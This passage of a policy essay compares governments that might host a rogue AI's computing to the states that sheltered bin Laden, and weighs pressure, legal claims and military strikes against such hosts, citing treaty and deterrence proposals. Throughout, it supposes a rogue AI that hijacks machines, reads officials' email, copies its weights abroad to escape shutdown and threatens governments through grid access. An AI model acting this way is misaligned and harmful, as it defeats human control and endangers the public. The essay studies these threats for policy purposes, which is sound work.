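How a government responds to a demand to remove a threat depends on whether it knows about the threat, whether it can act, and what it would lose by acting. The table describes four kinds of host and the approach that seems most promising for each.

| Host | Terrorist sanctuary | Hidden compute | Most promising approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A willing patron | Afghanistan under the Taliban | A government knowingly shelters the AI | Pressure, with force as a last resort |
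| A government too weak to act | Somalia in the 1990s | Chips run in territory the authorities do not control | Help for local forces, or a raid |
| An unwitting host | Kenya, where al-Qaeda had a secret cell | The AI rents or hijacks machines without the government's knowledge | Evidence and a request for help |
| A major power that values the facility for itself | No close equivalent | The AI runs in an important data center in the United States or China | Negotiation |

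One government can fit several of these descriptions. If a rogue AI rented chips in Virginia, the United States would be both an unwitting host and a major power. Five American companies hold over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, so an AI that rented or hijacked chips would probably find them in the United States or in a country that wants good relations with it.

### The Taliban as bin Laden's patron

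Bin Laden was useful to the Taliban. According to the 9/11 Commission, CIA officers had evidence that he was spending large amounts of money to help the Taliban, and the commission's staff later put al-Qaeda's support at up to about $20 million a year. His men also fought on the Taliban's side in the Afghan civil war. On September 9, 2001, two al-Qaeda men posing as journalists killed Ahmed Shah Massoud, the Taliban's most dangerous opponent. The Taliban gave up little by hosting the camps, because it had few other uses for the land.

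#### Requests and promises in 1998

In April 1998 Bill Richardson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, visited Afghanistan and asked the Taliban to expel bin Laden. They answered that they did not know where he was and that he was no threat to the United States.

Saudi Arabia had more influence, since only it, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates recognized the Taliban as Afghanistan's government. That summer the Saudi intelligence chief, Prince Turki bin Faisal, met the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, and apparently used both incentives and threats. Turki left with a promise that the Taliban would expel bin Laden.

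The missile strikes of August 20 briefly seemed to have helped. Two days later Omar told a State Department official that the strikes had been counterproductive but he was open to talks about bin Laden. Taliban delegates told the US ambassador to Pakistan that their culture forbade them to expel a man who had sought sanctuary. They then asked what would happen to bin Laden if he were sent to Saudi Arabia, which suggests they had not ruled out expelling him.

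When Turki returned in September and asked Omar to keep his promise, Omar refused. The two sides shouted at each other, and Saudi Arabia suspended diplomatic relations. Omar had not acted on the promise before the strikes either, so it is unclear whether they changed his mind or only gave him a reason to refuse openly.

#### Sanctions and other pressure

The United States warned the Taliban that it would hold them directly responsible for any further attacks by bin Laden's network. It then increased the pressure in several steps:

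- **July 1999:** President Clinton issued an order that in effect declared the Taliban regime a state sponsor of terrorism.
- **October 1999:** The UN Security Council approved economic and travel sanctions, to begin in November.
- **December 2000:** With Russia's support, the Security Council added an embargo on arms and military advisers, which the Taliban needed for their war against the Northern Alliance.

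As the first UN sanctions approached, Omar reshuffled his cabinet and hinted that bin Laden might leave. Officials in Washington wondered whether the Taliban wanted a face-saving way out. But at the end of 1999 the Taliban's council of ministers unanimously reaffirmed its support for bin Laden. The arms embargo had no visible effect on Omar and did not stop Pakistan's military help.

Two senior State Department officials suggested that Saudi Arabia offer the Taliban $250 million for bin Laden. If his support was worth $20 million a year, the offer would have covered more than 12 years of it. Richard Clarke opposed such a "huge grant to a regime as heinous as the Taliban," and the idea seems to have been quietly dropped. So nobody knows whether the Taliban would have given him up for money. But they did not hand him over in the weeks after September 11, when they risked losing the whole country.

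The 9/11 Commission's explanation is that Omar cared little about foreign trade and had almost no contact with Western governments, because he refused to meet non-Muslims. His ties to bin Laden were deep and personal, though their two groups sometimes quarreled. He had also executed at least one subordinate who opposed the policy, which gave the others a strong reason not to argue. Sudan had faced a similar demand in 1996, and bin Laden had left within weeks of UN sanctions. But Sudan's government wanted trade and better relations with its neighbors, which the sanctions threatened.

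#### Pakistan

Pakistan had more to lose than the Taliban, and its military intelligence service was the Taliban's main patron. In June 1999 Clinton suggested that Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif use Pakistan's control over Taliban oil supplies and Afghan imports through the port of Karachi to press the Taliban. Sharif proposed instead that Pakistani commandos capture bin Laden. The United States agreed to help train them, but the plan ended when General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Sharif that October.

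American officials were reluctant to press Pakistan harder. US law already punished the country for its nuclear weapons, so Washington had few incentives to offer. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, thought the only sanctions left would bankrupt Pakistan and might lead to "total chaos" in a nuclear-armed state with many radicals. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected a proposal to list Pakistan as a state sponsor of terrorism because she thought it would end American influence there.

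A host with a lot to lose can still be hard to pressure, because the government making the threat must be willing to carry it out. The United States, for example, did not want to ruin Pakistan.

### What a data center is worth to its host

Governments compete for data centers, which suggests that they expect to benefit. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes countries that offer abundant energy, fast permits and large subsidies to attract data centers. Residents can be less enthusiastic, because the centers use a lot of electricity and water and create few jobs. Some US counties have imposed moratoriums on new data centers.

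Suppose, as a simplified example, that a data center rents out all of its 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, and that the government takes a tenth of the income in taxes. The data center earns about $350 million a year (20,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours), and the government collects about $35 million. If a rogue AI rents 200 of the chips, it contributes only about $350,000 of those taxes. At $50,000 per chip, the data center is worth $1 billion.

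A building may matter more to the host government for the public services that rely on it than for the tax revenue it brings in. Banks, hospitals and government offices may keep their records there, as the long disruption after the Gulf strikes of March 2026 suggests. The armed forces may use it too, which gives the host another reason to protect it and an enemy a reason to attack it. Iran gave military use as its reason for attacking Amazon.

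#### Pressure that works on a host with more to lose

In the example, complying would be an easy decision, because a government that refused would risk a $1 billion data center and $35 million a year to keep a customer who brings in $350,000. The Taliban valued bin Laden himself, so they could not meet the United States' demand without giving up something they valued.

The host may also have legal powers that an outside government lacks. Brookings warns American companies that foreign governments may be able to force them to disclose data or change how they operate. The same powers would let a host order a cloud company to search its accounts for a rogue AI and suspend any that it is using.

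Pressure works less well if the facility exists mainly to run the AI. A government that has spent billions developing a model may be unwilling to switch it off, even if the model has begun to act outside its control. The government would lose the project as well as the rent the AI pays, and it would have to admit failure.

#### Reasons to defend the site

A host that values a data center can protect it with thicker walls, underground halls, jamming equipment and air defenses. Brookings notes that these measures are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by swarms of cheap drones. If such an attack succeeded, the host would have more reason to retaliate than the Taliban had after losing a few obstacle courses at training camps.

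Other governments may also want to defend the hardware. If American companies put enough of their most important computing abroad, Brookings expects the United States might take on new commitments to protect it. A strike on such a site could then involve the host, the owner's government and any country whose businesses relied on it. The camps had some foreign visitors, such as the Pakistanis who died there in August 1998, but no foreign company had billions of dollars invested in them.

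The host's losses also matter to the attacker, because a country that loses its hospital records or payment systems is less able, and probably less willing, to help look for the AI's other copies.

### Unwitting hosts and governments too weak to act

A government that learns a rogue AI is using machines in its country will usually want to stop it. The AI may be stealing computing power, breaking into local companies and making the country a target. So the striking state can share its evidence and ask for help, and the host can order the owner of the machines to suspend the AI's account. Force adds nothing useful in that case, since the people who control the hardware already want the AI stopped.

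Police cooperation against al-Qaeda led to raids and arrests in several countries in 1998. Before the embassy bombings that August, the CIA and Albanian authorities raided a forgery operation and another terrorist cell in Tirana, which may have prevented an attack on the US embassy there. After the bombings, authorities made arrests in Azerbaijan, Italy and Britain, and in September Germany arrested Abu Hajer, the most important bin Laden lieutenant captured up to that point. US missiles killed no al-Qaeda leader in August and September, but Clarke told Sandy Berger that the United States had never before helped bring about so many arrests of terrorists so quickly as it did in those two months.

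This comparison somewhat favors the police, because the most senior leaders stayed in Afghanistan, where no friendly police force could reach them. But it still shows that a willing government can do much that missiles cannot.

Telling the host has drawbacks. The host may doubt the evidence, as many people did after the al-Shifa strike, and the striking state may be unwilling to reveal how it got that evidence. Someone may also leak the warning, or the AI may be reading the officials' email. If the AI learns of the plan, it can send its weights abroad in minutes. After Clarke called the Emiratis in 1999, the desert camp emptied without a shot being fired, but the CIA lost a chance to find bin Laden there. A quiet request to the company that runs the machines could reduce the risk of a leak, provided the company can act before its government decides.

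#### Governments without control

A weak government may want to help but be unable to. In late 1999 Clarke's staff thought bin Laden would most likely go to Somalia if he left Afghanistan. Clarke also mentioned Yemen as a remote possibility, because it had vast uncontrolled spaces. Such places suited people who needed little more than land and weapons.

Remote areas would suit a large data center poorly, because it needs many megawatts of reliable power, good network connections and skilled staff. Someone could still place a container of chips there with a generator and a satellite link. An outside government would first have to find the container, and could then offer to send police or troops with the local government's consent. Bypassing such a host government would have few drawbacks, so this is the closest equivalent to striking a remote Afghan camp.

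A country that controls all its territory may still be too weak to find rented or hijacked machines, because it has no specialists who can search a cloud company's records. Technical help would be more useful to it than soldiers.

### Why a government might shelter a rogue AI knowingly

No government is known to have sheltered a rogue AI, so any account of why one would is speculative. One possible motive is money. An AI that earned or stole cryptocurrency could pay for protection, as bin Laden did, and a poor or isolated government might find even a few million dollars a year attractive.

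The AI's work could be worth more to the government. An AI that can break into computer networks could spy on the government's enemies or attack them, and the government could deny responsibility. It might also design weapons or do research that the country's own experts could not. A government under heavy sanctions would have more to gain and less to lose from sheltering the AI.

The government might also believe that it had the AI under control. If a military deployed an autonomous hacking system and then lost control of it, officials might keep it running because they hoped to recover it, or because shutting it down would reveal an operation they had denied. They would then be hosting it willingly, though they had never planned to.

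A government might also cooperate out of fear. An AI with access to a country's power grid or its leaders' private messages could threaten to use that access against the government. Officials might then protect the AI even though they would prefer to be rid of it. In that case, an outside offer to help remove it safely would probably do more good than another threat.

A willing patron would be harder to bargain with over an AI than over a terrorist leader. If the Taliban had handed bin Laden over, the United States could have confirmed that it had the right man and that he was no longer in Afghanistan. A government that hands over an AI's weights may have kept a copy. Inspectors could check that large data centers had stopped running the AI, but they could not prove that no copy remained. Suppression is therefore a more realistic demand than eradication.

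A government that sheltered an AI would also take a larger risk than the Taliban took in sheltering bin Laden. The Taliban's army was much bigger than the force bin Laden brought with him, but an AI running in a government's own data centers might learn to break into the systems that government depends on. That risk gives even a hostile government some reason to surrender the AI.

### The legal claim to strike without the host's consent

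The UN Charter generally forbids states from using force against each other, except with Security Council authorization or in self-defense when an armed attack occurs. The United States and some other countries claim that self-defense allows them to strike a group inside another country if that country's government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat.

The United States made this claim in September 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. It had used similar reasoning in August 1998, when it told the Security Council that, before firing its missiles, it had repeatedly urged Sudan and the Taliban to stop cooperating with bin Laden.

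Other governments and many lawyers dispute the claim. Mexico and Brazil have objected to it at the United Nations. Olivier Corten, a Belgian legal scholar, has argued that too few states have accepted the test for it to be law. Critics worry that powerful countries will decide for themselves which weaker ones are "unable." Supporters reply that a country under attack cannot be expected to do nothing just because its neighbor has lost control of a province.

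Of the four hosts, the test fits a willing patron best, followed by a government too weak to act. An unwitting host is neither unwilling nor unable until someone has told it about the threat. The American legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who in 2012 proposed a framework for applying the test, argued that the threatened state should normally seek the host's cooperation first and give it a reasonable time to respond. For a terrorist camp, that might mean weeks. If an AI could copy itself abroad in 14 minutes, an impatient government could use that as an excuse to call any delay unreasonable, although by then a strike might also be too late.

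A government would also have to show that an armed attack had occurred or, on a broader and more disputed reading, was imminent. A cyberattack that killed people, like the one in RAND's exercise, might qualify, but theft of computing power almost certainly would not. It is unsettled whether software acting on nobody's behalf can carry out an armed attack, because lawyers developed these rules for states and groups of people.

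### Force against a nuclear-armed host

A nuclear-armed country can retaliate whatever the legal position. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider nuclear deterrence central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Each knew that if it attacked, the other could still destroy it in a second strike. Bombing one data center with conventional missiles is far from total war, but the host could not be sure the attack would end there.

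Even a small risk of nuclear war can outweigh the benefit of a strike. Suppose a strike has a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, and the rogue AI could cause an equally large catastrophe if left alone. The strike is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of that catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, the attacker has a 50 percent chance of hitting the right building, and there is a 20 percent chance that no other copy could carry on. The strike then reduces the danger by only 1 percentage point (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2).

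These numbers are invented, and changing one of them can change the conclusion. Someone who thought the catastrophe was certain would calculate a reduction of 10 percentage points and favor the strike. Much of the disagreement over attacking data centers in nuclear-armed countries comes from different estimates of that danger.

#### Yudkowsky's proposal of 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered the danger close to certain. He argued in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that if anyone built a superhuman AI under existing conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He wanted governments to ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and to track all chips sold.

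If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He did not propose a nuclear strike. He used "rogue datacenter" to mean a site whose human operators defied the ban. His argument was about preventing a dangerous AI from being built, so it offers little guidance about one that already exists and can copy itself.

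#### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

A later paper from the same institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty based on a similar idea. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would limit the training of AI models and monitor clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about the size needed to run one copy of the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier.

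The draft allows "protective actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence. The main terms are:

- Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- Members may then sabotage the work through cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force.
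- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and members may not use it as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.
- The attacking member must explain its purpose publicly and say what would make it stop.
- Other members agree not to treat an action that follows these rules as a reason to retaliate.

These terms include a public list of targets and conditions, which could make a country under attack less likely to mistake a limited strike for the start of a larger war. But a country outside the agreement has not promised not to retaliate, and the draft would be hardest to enforce against a nuclear-armed one. The preliminary steps are also too slow for an AI that is already copying itself. The emergency exception would probably apply in that case, so the attacker would skip the safeguards when its evidence was likely to be weakest.

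#### Sabotage as deterrence between states

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a standoff in which the threat of sabotage deters states from racing to superintelligence, and which does not depend on a treaty. They expected rivals to act out of fear that the leading country, or an AI that had escaped that country's control, would dominate them, and because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They compared this standoff to nuclear deterrence and thought it already described the great powers' position.

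Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. In his version the United States is ahead and China considers sabotage, though he notes that the roles could be reversed:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
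3. If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25). Each estimate assumes that the earlier claims are true, so the multiplication is valid even if the claims are related. The estimates are one researcher's judgment.

Delaney thinks China might begin with cyberattacks and covert damage to cables or power connections. Missile strikes are much higher on his scale of escalation, and nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure are higher still. He says China might never go that far, because it may fear American retaliation or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. Attacking a rival's civilian AI projects would also break with how states normally behave, though he notes that ideas about acceptable strategy can change quickly.

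Another objection is that there is no clear threshold. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project grows by small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Delaney replies that uncertainty can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, which probably makes it more careful. Limited sabotage could also show where China's limits lay before anyone fired a missile.

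Uncertainty is a bigger problem for the state that has to decide when to act. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that great powers have often misjudged their rivals' technology, as with the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the recent models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. American and British aircraft confirmed a secret Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but an improvement in an AI model sends no similar physical evidence across a border.

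*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, the source of the strike-delay model, supports studying attacks on AI infrastructure but calls them an extreme escalation.

Deterrence between states also depends on the threatened government being able to stop what it is doing. If a rogue AI had escaped into Chinese data centers, China's leaders might want it removed as much as anyone. Delaney notes that an out-of-control superintelligence could disempower both the United States and China. The two governments would then have more reason to cooperate than in an ordinary race. But a standing threat of sabotage could discourage cooperation, because a government that expected an attack if it lost control of an AI would have a strong reason to hide the loss.

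#### The CNAS report of 2026

*Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on August 27, 2026, brought the idea of striking Chinese data centers to wider attention. It considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks, might affect competition between the United States and China.

News coverage made the report sound more warlike than its recommendations are. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* says that the report's author, former US official Jacob Stokes, suggested bombing. But the passages it quotes describe a range of options for a state whose rival is ahead. Stokes preferred sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which he thought might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Missiles and bombs were "the final option" and "the most dangerous."

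The report's summary makes nine recommendations, none of which is to bomb data centers. The closest is to hold an exercise exploring under what circumstances and how American leaders might try to keep China from building AGI. Others are to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first, and to create diplomatic channels on AI with China and with American allies. Planning an intervention is still a serious step, but the exercise might not favor one.

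CNAS also gives a reason to doubt that such a strike would be worth the risk. It argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. If so, Delaney's first claim is less likely to be true, and a rival has less to fear from losing the race.

The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times responded angrily in an editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?* It stresses that China and the United States are both nuclear powers, and calls talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism." The editorial is hardly a neutral account of the report, but the suspicion it expresses could matter in an emergency. If American officials warned China that a rogue AI was running in one of its data centers, Chinese officials might wonder whether the warning was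 an excuse to shut down or bomb a competitor.
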